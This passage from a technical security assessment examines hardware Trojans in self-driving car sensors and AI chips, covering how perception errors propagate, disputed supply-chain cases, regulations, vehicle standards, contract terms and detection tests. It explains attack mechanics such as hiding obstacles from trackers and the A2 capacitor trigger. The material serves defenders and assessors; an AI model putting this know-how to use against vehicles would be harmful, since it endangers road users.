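The design with separate tracks looks best, but its 14 per cent rate of safety-critical incidents under reverse replay contradicts the paper's introduction, which puts the rate below 5 per cent for all attacks. The low figures in the last row mean very little, because the test counted only danger that the car wrongly perceived, whereas removing an object makes a dangerous scene look safe.

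The tracking results are more informative about removed objects. With LiDAR alone, the attack added 0.49 missed objects per frame. Ordinary fusion cut this to 0.06, presumably because the camera still detected the object. The figure was 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with separate tracks. Both designs treat a disagreement between the sensors as a sign of a false object, so they discarded real objects that only the camera had detected. They reduced needless braking but lost most of ordinary fusion's protection against object removal, the more dangerous payload. An assessor who reads that a fusion system "resists spoofing" should therefore ask which payload the test used.

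### How tracking, prediction and planning change an error

The tracker links detections from frame to frame and usually ignores an object until it has appeared several times. This filters out brief false objects, but can also help an attacker who is hiding a real one. Suppose an attack erases an obstacle from 96 per cent of frames, and the car needs three detections in a row to accept a new object. At ten frames a second, the 2.2 seconds in the stopping example contain 22 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that the obstacle appears in at least one of them is 59 per cent, but the chance that it appears in three in a row is only about 0.1 per cent. Real frames are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. Hiding an obstacle that the car had already accepted would be harder, because trackers keep objects through short gaps in detection.

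A wrong class can also disrupt the tracker. Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded data. The tracker dropped the car's track, along with its past movements, and started a new one for a motorcycle. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the software made no forecast for a vehicle that the sensors could still detect. A Trojan that changes only labels may therefore disrupt motion prediction as well as sign reading.

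Prediction can turn a small error in an object's speed into a large error in its position a few seconds later. *Hacking predictors means hacking cars* found that two predictors were sensitive almost entirely to an object's most recent position and speed, and that small changes to their inputs could make a simulated car stop suddenly. An attacker may therefore be able to make a car brake hard by creating a false vehicle some distance away that appears to be heading into the car's path.

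Ordinary engineering precautions can stop the same error. Apollo smooths the movements of objects before predicting them, and may make no prediction for objects that move too slowly. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would block a published attack that makes a parked car seem to move, although the attack works against the prediction network on its own.

The final effect of a false reading depends on the planner. An undetected obstacle directly ahead is dangerous almost anywhere, while a misread sign or a wrong forecast matters only in certain traffic. High success rates in tests of single components are therefore weak evidence about crashes. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four under sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, found a similar gap in 48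 studies of attacks on perception, most of which used recorded data or simulation. They add that papers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack in question.

The gap leaves the danger uncertain, because some published attacks would probably fail in a complete car, while some modest component errors might grow into serious ones. Zhang and colleagues also left out end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a system has no separate tracker or planner where an assessor could check whether an error has disappeared.

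### One trigger, many vehicles

Engineers often justify a second sensor by multiplying failure probabilities. If each of two LiDARs has a one-in-a-million chance, q, of failing dangerously in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is q², or one in a trillion. Random faults are rarely quite independent, because heat or a bad production batch can affect both sensors, but the estimate is often a reasonable starting point.

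It breaks down if both sensors contain the same implant. Let c be the probability that someone triggers it in that hour. The probability of losing both sensors is then approximately

q² + c.

Even if c were one in 100 million, the true risk would be 10,000 times the calculated risk. These values are illustrative, and no test can measure c, because it depends on what an attacker decides to do. A second LiDAR of a different make would help more than a second identical unit, provided the two makes do not share the tampered component.

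The same error can distort estimates for a fleet. If 10,000 cars are on the road at all times and each has one dangerous random fault per million hours, one car fails about every 100 hours, and two fail within the same minute about once in 137 years. A second fleet of the same size has no random faults, but a shared implant makes all its cars fail together once in a million hours. The average failure rate per car is the same in both fleets, but an emergency service that could cope with the first fleet's failures one by one could not cope with 10,000 at once.

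A good safety record provides almost no evidence about an implant that nobody has triggered yet. It is better evidence about random faults, because after 100 million hours without a given kind of fault, one could be about 95 per cent confident that its rate was below three per 100 million hours.

If an obstacle requires hard braking in one of every 1,000 moments of driving, a random loss of detection will usually occur when the road is clear, but an attacker can wait for an obstacle before triggering the loss. An assessor should therefore leave deliberate attacks out of the failure-rate calculation and treat them separately, assuming that the trigger arrives at a bad moment and working out how many vehicles it reaches.

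That number depends on the trigger. A marked stop sign affects cars one after another, so the operator may have time to withdraw the rest after the first crash. A light signal like the one in the LiDAR tests reaches only vehicles within range. A Trojan that waits for a preset date could act in the whole fleet at once, if the chip has access to a clock and needs no further preparation in each car. Even a fail-safe payload could then be dangerous, because several hundred cars stopped in their lanes across a city might block ambulances.

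## Judging suppliers: known cases, government restrictions and vehicle standards

An assessor has to judge both how much harm a tampered part could do and how likely it is that a supplier has tampered with it. Nobody has a reliable figure for that likelihood, because victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet and a Trojan that is never triggered may never be discovered.

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in an AI accelerator or vehicle sensor in service. The usually cited cases involve a programmable chip, server boards, pagers and a data-centre GPU, and the evidence for them varies widely.

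### Hidden access in the ProASIC3 chip

*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the US company Actel developed and sold for military and industrial use. Actel, by then part of Microsemi, stated that nobody could read a customer's configuration back from the chip, even with all optional protections off.

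The researchers generated programming files with Actel's software and found in them some of the commands that the chip accepts through its JTAG port, a standard connection for testing chips. They tried other commands and measured the chip's power consumption to work out what each one did. One function, protected by a secret key, read back the chip's configuration. The researchers called it a backdoor because, unlike ordinary undocumented test commands, it bypassed the customer's protection. The function is part of the silicon, so no update can remove it.

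Microsemi replied that it disables the internal test facility in every chip it ships, and that once a customer has programmed a chip, the facility opens only with the customer's passcode (reproduced in Schneier, 2012, *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*). The researchers answered that customers had to set a special fuse to get this protection and that Microsemi did not tell them so. They also said they could extract the passcode and that one backdoor key worked on four product families. Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* reports that Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

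The two sides therefore agree that the interface exists, but it remains unclear how well Microsemi protected it and why it could read customers' data. One security researcher quoted by Schneier thought it was a debugging feature, perhaps part of a JTAG design that Actel had bought from another company. That seems more likely than sabotage, since a factory would find it very hard to add such a complex function to a finished design. After a draft leaked, news stories blamed China, but Skorobogatov says the researchers never made that claim.

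The researchers had a commercial interest too. Woods worked for Quo Vadis Labs, which owned the measuring technique, and a letter to government bodies about the discovery asked for more funding. It also stated that 99 per cent of chips are made in China, which was far from true. These are reasons to discount the letter's warnings about attacks on "potentially millions of systems", but they don't undermine the finding itself.

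The case shows that a chip sold for its security can contain a powerful means of access that its buyers don't know about. It does not show a Trojan with a trigger and a payload, and the chip was not an AI accelerator. But if a car's AI accelerator runs on an FPGA with a similar flaw, anyone who can reach the test port could copy the configuration, add a Trojan and load the result, whatever the designer's motives. To reach the port, they would need to open the computer or find a board on which another processor is wired to it.

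### The disputed implants on server boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden chips the size of a grain of rice on server boards made by Supermicro, a US company, and had reached Apple and Amazon this way. Apple (2018) denied ever finding malicious chips in any server or contacting the FBI about such an incident. It suggested that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server. Bloomberg stood by its reporting (Fortune, 2018).

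Supermicro (2018) then had an outside firm test a sample of its boards. The sample included the type of board shown in the article and boards bought by companies the article named. The firm found no malicious hardware. This is useful evidence against a widespread implant but not against a few altered boards meant for particular customers. If one board in 1,000 carried an implant, a random sample of 100 would miss it 90 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 boards for a 95 per cent chance of including one with an implant.

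Bloomberg returned to the subject in 2021, claiming that 14 former officials knew of federal scrutiny of Supermicro products and that the FBI had monitored some of the company's workers from about 2012 (quoted in Schneier, 2021, *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*). Supermicro (2021) called the article inaccurate and said that no government agency had ever contacted it about such investigations. It also quoted the National Security Agency (NSA), which could not confirm that the incident had happened.

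Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, notes that the second article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources, and that none of the alleged chips had surfaced in public. Bloomberg has never retracted the first article. Even if an investigation took place, it would show that officials were suspicious, not that anyone altered a board. Apple and Supermicro had an interest in denying the story, but the US agencies that rejected it had much less reason to protect either company. The case remains unconfirmed, and an assessor should not count it as a precedent.

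Better evidence of interference with computer equipment comes from the United States. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how NSA staff intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed implants and sent it on. The implants were for surveillance, and many were firmware. The interceptions are a precedent for tampering in transit, but not for designing a Trojan into a chip.

### The explosive pagers of 2024

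On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at the same time. That attack and a second one using walkie-talkies the next day killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Western security sources told Reuters that the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad was behind the operation. In November 2024, the Israeli prime minister's office confirmed that the prime minister had approved it.

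*How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, describes a pager battery pack that contained six grams of plastic explosive between two cells, and a detonator without metal parts, which X-rays did not reveal. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners, a check the attackers had evidently prepared for, and found nothing suspicious.

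The attackers had also prepared for questions about the supplier. The pager carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company, under a licence agreement, and the company's chairman said he knew nothing of the plot. Web shops listed the battery, and users of two battery forums discussed it, although it was not on the market. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters that such a history is necessary so that a buyer who looks will find something. The salesperson kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's buyer agreed.

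Measuring how much energy the batteries stored might have exposed the pagers. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of each battery's volume, so the battery stored much less energy than expected for its weight of 35 grams. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly but kept handing out pagers until hours before the explosions.

This is the clearest proof that a state can tamper with thousands of products through what looks like an ordinary supplier. It also shows that company records, a known brand and favourable comments online are weak evidence that a supplier is honest. But the attackers hid an explosive, a different task from altering a processor so that it misreads a road sign. The buyer also could not order openly from a large manufacturer and visit its factory, as a car maker can.

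### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20, an AI chip for data centres that the company had designed to comply with US export restrictions. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked the company for explanations and supporting documents.

Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator justified the summons by citing unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also cited a proposal by US lawmakers to require tracking functions in exported chips. One such bill, the Chip Security Act, had been before Congress since May. Neither the experts' supposed statement nor the proposal is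 evidence about the circuits in an H20, and the regulator announced no findings from examining one.

Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that no government should require such functions, because criminals and hostile states could exploit them. The argument is serious, but Nvidia has an interest in making it, since it would have to build the functions and could lose foreign customers over them. About a week later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging firms from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work.

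The episode is evidence of distrust between two governments, but it provides no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because outsiders cannot check it against the chip's design. The most useful lesson for a car maker is that if a government requires chips by law to have a remote control, the supplier will add one openly, and the buyer will need to know who can use it.

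### How likely is a Trojan in a car's AI chip?

Sceptics can point out that an attacker nearly always has an easier method than a hardware Trojan. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes many real attacks on AI software. More than 100 malicious models turned up on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and in late 2022 a fake package with the name of a genuine component stole data from users of PyTorch, a common tool for building neural networks. The paper's section on hardware cites only research. Firmware is also an easier target, and *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* (Tom's Hardware) reports three different firmware implants.

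A supplier also has much to lose. A LiDAR maker caught putting a Trojan in its sensors would be unlikely to get another order from a car maker. It would have to weigh that loss against the value of a payload it might never use, and every compromised sensor it sold would be evidence against it.

But the company may not be the one that decides whether to insert a Trojan. A government can order a supplier to cooperate or place an agent among its engineers, and a front company like the one behind the pagers has no business to protect. A state may also accept heavy losses if one implant reaches a whole model line.

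Detection is also weak. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, says the attack can be hard to detect before a system goes into service. He has an interest in presenting the attack as powerful, and nobody has yet looked for it in a manufactured chip. But few buyers inspect accelerators at all, so the lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring.

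A short calculation shows how much less. Let h be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has put a Trojan in a vehicle accelerator now in service. Let d be the probability that the public would know about such a Trojan by now. If the record contains no case, the probability falls to

h(1 − d)/(1 − hd).

Suppose h is 10 per cent. If d, the chance of discovery, is 90 per cent, a clean record lowers the probability to 1.1 per cent. If d is 10 per cent, it lowers the probability only to 9.1 per cent. Sceptics and their critics disagree largely about d, which no one has measured.

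For private cars, the sceptics probably have the better argument. An attacker who can sign a malicious update or hide code in a sensor's firmware has little reason to alter a chip. The reply to the sceptics is stronger for military vehicles and large robotaxi fleets, where a state might have a strong motive and good software security might block the easier attacks. In both cases it makes sense to secure the firmware and the update system first.

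### Restrictions based on a supplier's country

Governments have not waited for a confirmed Trojan. Most of their measures depend on a supplier's country, owners or place of work.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US connected-vehicle rule | Issued January 2025; applies to software from model year 2027 and to hardware from 2030 | Communication hardware, and communication and self-driving software, with links to China or Russia |
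| US defence law on LiDAR | Passed December 2024; applies from mid-2026 | Purchase and use of Chinese LiDARs by the Defense Department |
| SAFE LiDAR Act | US bill, introduced December 2025 | Chinese LiDARs in wider use, including self-driving cars |
| Connected Vehicle Security Act | US bill, under debate in the Senate in July 2026 | Connected vehicles and technology with Chinese links, including some companies with Chinese owners |
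| Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act | Proposed by the European Commission in January 2026 | High-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles |
| Chinese guidance on the H20 | Notices to companies, reported August 2025 | Use of the chip, especially in government work |

The US rule already affects sales. Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, reports that Ford has asked for authorisation to keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus in the United States because the car has software installed in China. The rule applies whether or not the government finds anything wrong with that software.

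As issued in January 2025, the rule leaves out most of the hardware that matters for perception. Its definition of communication hardware excludes parts used only for sensing, such as LiDARs, radars and cameras. For self-driving systems, it restricts the software but not the AI chips, and its definition of software excludes firmware that controls a device. The implant that Hallyburton and Pajic put in a LiDAR would therefore fall outside the rule, even if a Chinese company had written it. Because compliance concerns only where certain components come from, an assessor cannot treat it as a test for tampering.

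The proposed Connected Vehicle Security Act would go further. Its ownership thresholds could affect car makers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, warned that the bill would need substantial revision before it could become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

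#### What the argument from jurisdiction can support

Supporters of these measures argue that a Chinese company must obey the Chinese government, which could order it to alter a product or hand over data. An inspection cannot rule this out, because a clean sensor could later receive a malicious update. This is a reasonable argument about what a government could demand, but it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a particular part.

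The dispute over Hesai, a large Chinese LiDAR maker, shows how easily the two are confused. The Pentagon put Hesai on a list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and Hesai threatened to sue (Kurtenbach, 2024, *Chinese tech company threatens to sue US over claim of military links*). Hesai then sued, and a federal judge upheld the listing in July 2025. The case was about the company's connections, not altered sensors. American LiDAR makers would gain from a ban and Hesai would lose, so an assessor should treat public statements from either side as advocacy.

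China has applied the same argument to American companies, including Nvidia, and in 2021 its military barred Tesla cars from its premises because of their cameras. A supplier's nationality also does not determine who can access a part, since a European sensor may contain Chinese components and a dishonest engineer can work for a supplier in any country.

Remote access to a vehicle may matter more than who owns the supplier. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that China will require new cars with driver assistance to record data, allow remote management and have their safety monitored continuously. These functions have legitimate uses, but if they remain active in cars sold abroad, whoever runs them can access the vehicle without a Trojan. A buyer can ask what the functions can do, where the servers are and whether the export version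 omits these functions.

### What the vehicle standards ask of a supplier

Car makers usually answer questions about suppliers by pointing to four documents. None was written mainly to detect a dishonest supplier.

| Document | What a supplier has to contribute | Where the assessment relies on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety analysis, failure rates and an agreed division of work | Failure data, and assumptions about how the part will be used |
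| ISO/SAE 21434 | Evidence of its cybersecurity work and an agreed division of responsibilities | The description of its own threats, processes and subcontractors |
| UN Regulation 155 | Whatever the car maker needs to show that it manages supplier risks | Documents that the supplier gives to the car maker |
| UL 4600 | Evidence for the car maker's argument that the vehicle is safe | Claims about a component that outsiders cannot examine |

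ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. For the highest resulting level, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. The car maker and the supplier sign a development interface agreement, which sets out who does which work and what evidence they exchange.

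This calculation excludes Trojans because they are not random failures. The standard calls for safety engineers to communicate with their cybersecurity colleagues, but other standards cover attacks. Many chips are also developed without a particular car in mind. The supplier then states its assumptions about how customers will use the chip. The car maker has to check that these assumptions hold in its vehicle, but it rarely has the means to check the supplier's account of the circuits.

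Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company identifies what it needs to protect, works out how someone might attack it, and rates how feasible each attack is and how much harm it would cause. The car maker has to assess a supplier's ability to do this work and agree with the supplier on who is responsible for what. The standard prescribes no particular test for hardware Trojans.

The feasibility rating depends heavily on who the assessor imagines as the attacker. One method in an annex to the standard adds points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires, and a high total means low feasibility. For an outsider who wants to alter a LiDAR's firmware, up to six months of work scores 17 points, expert skill 6 and confidential knowledge 7. These alone total 30, and 25 or more counts as "very low" feasibility. An engineer at the firmware supplier might need a week (1 point)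 and the same expertise (6 points). If she already has the knowledge, access and equipment, the total is 7, which counts as "high". A supplier that rates only outside attackers can therefore follow the method correctly and still miss the risk from its own staff.

UN Regulation 155 is law in the European Union and the other countries that apply it, but not in the United States. In the EU it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A car maker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which the authorities must renew at least every three years, and then an approval for each vehicle type. The car maker must show how it manages risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes replacing an authorised sensor with an unauthorised one and adding hardware that intercepts data.

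The legal duty falls on the car maker, and the authority does not approve each chip supplier. Officials or their technical services check documents and run some tests on the vehicle. They can see whether the car maker has a process for supplier risks, but a chip with a dormant Trojan could pass through that process even if all the documents are correct.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles. It centres on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. An independent assessor looks for gaps in the argument. This gives the assessor the best opening to ask about Trojans, because the safety case relies on the claim that the accelerator runs the network loaded onto it. The standard does not specify how to prove that claim, so weak evidence, such as a supplier's declaration, may stand unless the assessor rejects it.

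A certificate is still useful even when it rests on the supplier's own statements. A supplier with good records and a process for handling vulnerabilities is less risky than one without them, whether or not anyone is dishonest.

### What to demand in a contract

A clause that says "this product contains no backdoors" is of little use, because the parties may later disagree about what a backdoor is, as they did over the ProASIC3. A better clause asks for facts that the buyer can check, and gives the buyer the means to check them. An assessor can ask the car maker to obtain the following from suppliers of sensors and accelerators:

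- The names and sites of all the companies that design, manufacture, package, assemble or program the part, including the vendors of purchased circuit blocks. The supplier should need written consent to change any of them.
- A complete list of test, debugging and update interfaces, with the state of each one on delivery and the names of those who hold the keys. The supplier should warrant that no other function can read or change protected data.
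- A description of every remote function, including those that a government requires, and a way for the car maker to turn it off.
- The origin of all firmware, a record of who reviewed it before signing, and access to the source code for an independent examiner.
- The right to take samples from any delivery, chosen by the buyer, and have a laboratory dismantle them. The supplier should also keep untouched samples from each production batch.
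- Enough design data for that laboratory to compare the chip with its layout, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
- The original network and the converted one, if the supplier prepares the network for its chip, together with the version of every tool it used.
- A threat analysis that treats the supplier's own employees and subcontractors as possible attackers.
- Prompt notice of any suspected tampering at the supplier or its subcontractors, and help in tracing the affected parts to individual vehicles.

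The same terms should cover spare parts and repairs, since a workshop can replace a sensor long after delivery. The buyer should also check that the supplier has the assets or insurance to back its promises, because a penalty clause would not have deterred the company that sold the pagers.

A small robot maker cannot expect Nvidia to hand over the layout of a GPU, and Nvidia may refuse even a large car maker. A customer that is refused can ask for a report from a laboratory that both sides accept, or join other customers in paying for one. If the supplier refuses that too, the assessor should record the chip's integrity as an assumption and ask the car maker to show what would happen if that assumption were false.

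## Testing hardware before it is installed

A car maker can obtain design data and sample parts through a contract, but someone still has to examine them. Nearly every test for a Trojan compares the part with a reference, such as a specification, a trusted part or the layout. The reference can contain the same Trojan, so an assessor should ask where the reference came from as well as how sensitive the test is.

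| Test | Access needed | Reference | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and formal verification | Source code or netlist | A written specification | Trojans in the code that violate a stated property | Anything the specification omits; later changes |
| Functional tests | A working part | The correct outputs | Triggers that occur during the tests | Rare, delayed or physical triggers |
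| Power and electromagnetic measurement | A working part | Trusted parts of the same model | Fairly large added circuits | Trojans smaller than the normal differences between parts |
| Impedance measurement | The sensor's electrical contacts | A trusted sensor of the same model | Added circuits | Slight changes to ordinary components |
| Imaging | Sample chips to destroy | The layout | Added or exchanged cells | Cells that look alike; Trojans already in the layout |

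### Checking the design

A reviewer with the source code can look for suspicious logic, such as a counter without an obvious purpose, before the foundry makes the chip. This is slow in a design with thousands of lines, and the buyer of a finished accelerator seldom gets the code. Tools such as FANCI and VeriTrust flag such logic automatically, but Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) point out in *TrojanWhisper* that a careful attacker can evade these tools and that people still have to analyse the results.

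Formal verification covers every possible input instead of a sample. An engineer states a property, and a program tries to prove that the circuit always has it. For an accelerator, one useful property would be that every weight reaching the multipliers equals the weight the software sent. The proof would fail if the code contained a circuit like the one Warnecke and colleagues designed, which replaces weights before they reach the multipliers. But it would succeed for an accelerator that altered only the final scores, because the property does not cover them.

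Large circuits also have too many states to check one by one. Each one-bit storage cell doubles the number, so a circuit with 300 cells has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. Verification programs can avoid listing them all, but the check may still need more time or memory than any computer has.

AI made machine-checked proofs much cheaper during 2026, mainly in mathematics and software. It is unclear whether they have also become cheaper in commercial chip design. Even if they have, the car maker still needs access to the code and a specification complete enough to rule out a Trojan.

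A proof about the design also does not show that the foundry built the chip faithfully. The proof covers the code, and the design house can check that the layout matches the code. But the foundry makes the chip from the layout, and it can add or swap gates without changing any file that the proof covers.

### Functional tests and rare triggers

A functional test feeds inputs to the finished part and compares the outputs with the correct ones. It does no damage and needs no design data, so a car maker can run it on every part. But it exposes a dormant Trojan only if one of the inputs activates it.

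Suppose each random test has a probability p of containing the trigger. The chance that the Trojan escapes N independent tests is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If the trigger is one particular 32-bit pattern, p is 1/2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. After a billion tests, the chance that the Trojan has gone undetected is still 79 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of catching it requires about 13 billion tests, which take about three and a half hours at a million a second. For a 64-bit pattern, reaching the same chance at the same rate would take about 1.75 million years.

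Testers can raise the probability of triggering a Trojan by choosing inputs that produce rare values inside the circuit, but attackers can lower it by adding conditions to the trigger. Faruque and colleagues cite a catalogue of Trojans in which the rarest triggers have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²³.

The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of success, whatever came before. If a counter activates the Trojan at the millionth image, the first 999,999 tests cannot expose it, and the next one is certain to activate it. If the tester resets the chip after each image, as the design tool's own checks did in *FINN-Tro*, p is zero and increasing N does not help.

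A digital test also cannot activate a Trojan triggered by ultrasound or a laser. The tester has to send physical signals to the part and vary their type, strength and frequency. Wang and colleagues expect this to expose some of their sensor Trojans, but not those that require a long signal or a particular pattern. Testing 800 sound frequencies at five strengths, for example, would take more than five and a half hours per sensor at five seconds per combination. That is feasible for a few samples in a laboratory, but not for every part on a production line.

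### Power measurements and manufacturing variation

Even a dormant Trojan usually draws some power and may slow nearby signals. A tester can therefore look for one without knowing its trigger, by running the same program on a suspect chip and a trusted one and comparing their power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or signal delays.

The extra power a Trojan draws is hard to detect because untampered chips also differ in power consumption, as their transistors vary slightly in size and composition. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 2 per cent and the Trojan adds 0.02 per cent. A limit that rejects the 5 per cent of untampered chips with the highest consumption would reject about 5.1 per cent of the tampered ones, hardly better than choosing at random. Measuring each chip 1,000 times would not help, because repetition averages out measurement errors but not real differences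 between chips.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the smallest detectable Trojan at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the size of the whole design. Estimates of the area HAMLOCK adds fall on both sides of this limit.

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a Trojan well below the limit and had it manufactured in a simple processor. Its trigger needs as little as one added gate among about 100,000. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, the gate moves a little charge onto a capacitor. In ordinary programs, the wire switches so seldom that the charge leaks away. A program written by the attacker switches the wire rapidly until the capacitor fills, and the Trojan then gives that program full control of the processor. A digital counter built for the same job took 91 cells.

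The processor drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts, depending on the program, and the readings for each program varied by up to 3 microwatts. In simulation, the trigger circuit used at most 0.5 microwatts. It slowed the chosen wire by about one picosecond, or roughly 0.03 per cent of a clock cycle. (The paper gives 0.33 per cent, but its figures imply the lower value.) Either effect would be very hard to find among the normal differences between chips.

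The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary programs did not trigger it, though five is a small sample. Design verification would also have missed it, because the foundry adds the gate afterwards and digital simulation does not model a slowly charging capacitor. However, the attacker has to run a program on the processor, as in the attacks on GPU memory.

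Electromagnetic measurement can focus on a small part of the chip, which reduces interference from everything else. According to Yang and colleagues, this still fails against the A2 Trojan, whose emissions appear only when someone triggers it. They also describe a method that needs no trusted chip for comparison because it compares a chip with itself at different moments, but it works only if a test activates the Trojan. Wang and colleagues expect electromagnetic measurements to miss sensor Trojans that consist only of slightly altered components.

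Power measurements may be more useful for choosing which parts to examine further. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to screen microcontrollers after quick functional tests and before laboratory examinations that take days or weeks per part. A neural network learns the normal power pattern of a device running a standard program, then flags devices that deviate from it.

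The network can be trained without examples of Trojans, which testers rarely have. But it must be trained on Trojan-free devices, or it will learn the Trojan's power consumption as normal.

### Impedance tests of sensors

Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current, and it changes with frequency. An added circuit that monitors a sensor's voltage gives the current another path and so lowers the impedance slightly. Suppose the sensor has a resistance of 10,000 ohms at the measuring point and the Trojan adds a path of 10 million ohms. The combined resistance is

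(10,000 × 10,000,000) / 10,010,000 ≈ 9,990 ohms,

a fall of 0.1 per cent. Ordinary resistors often vary by 1 per cent, so this reading alone would not look suspicious. Measuring at many frequencies gives the tester more to compare, because capacitors and diodes in the Trojan also change how the impedance varies with frequency.

Wang and colleagues suggest this test for their added recognition circuits, provided the tester has a profile of a trusted sensor. They expect it to be less effective when the attacker has only lengthened a wire, and they do not report trying it on their own sensors. A car maker without a trusted sensor could compare units from different factories or production dates, although this would miss a Trojan present in all of them.

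### Imaging a finished chip

Examiners usually have to destroy a chip to see its circuits in detail. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact need a particle accelerator to reach a similar resolution, and infrared images show less detail.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested destructive imaging on chips from four manufacturing generations, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer generations with smaller components. The researchers assumed that the original layout was free of Trojans and that an attacker altered the chip during manufacture or transport.

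Because the chips already existed, one team altered their layout files to create discrepancies for the other team to find, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each file differed from its chip at ten random positions. At four positions the chip appeared to have an extra logic cell, and at six it appeared to have the wrong one. In total, the team made 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

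The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the layout and cropped out each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias, tiny vertical metal connections, where the layout showed only empty filler. To find exchanged cells, it compared each cell with another of its supposed type.

| Generation | Added cells found | Exchanged cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Computer analysis |
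|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. Dust or debris obscured 161 cells. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, so a clean room and a microscope designed for chips should improve the results.

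The 2023 study's success in finding added cells is encouraging even for Trojans like A2, although the study did not include A2 itself. Yang and colleagues saw little hope for visual inspection in 2016, because their malicious gate looks almost the same as all the others. An examiner with the layout, however, only needs to notice a gate where the layout has none.

The time and false alarms involved are a bigger obstacle for an AI chip. Puschner and colleagues examined less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip, although they call their method scalable to large chips. At the same rate, a 400-square-millimetre chip would occupy one microscope for about 15,000 hours, or 20 months, and produce about 150,000 false alarms. Several microscopes could share the work, but current AI chips pose a further difficulty because their components are smaller than those in the study.

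The examined chip can never go into a car, so testers have to judge the rest of the batch by its results. This is reasonable if the foundry altered the masks, the templates from which it prints every chip, but not if a packaging firm substituted a few chips among thousands.

### Better detection and cells that look alike

A second analysis of the same images, in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026), found all 24 exchanged cells, including the three missed in 2023. The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. They combined 50 examples of each cell type and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then calculated

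similarity = matching vias / total vias,

so two cells with the same via pattern score 1. The software raises an alarm if a cell matches another type better than the one the layout shows.

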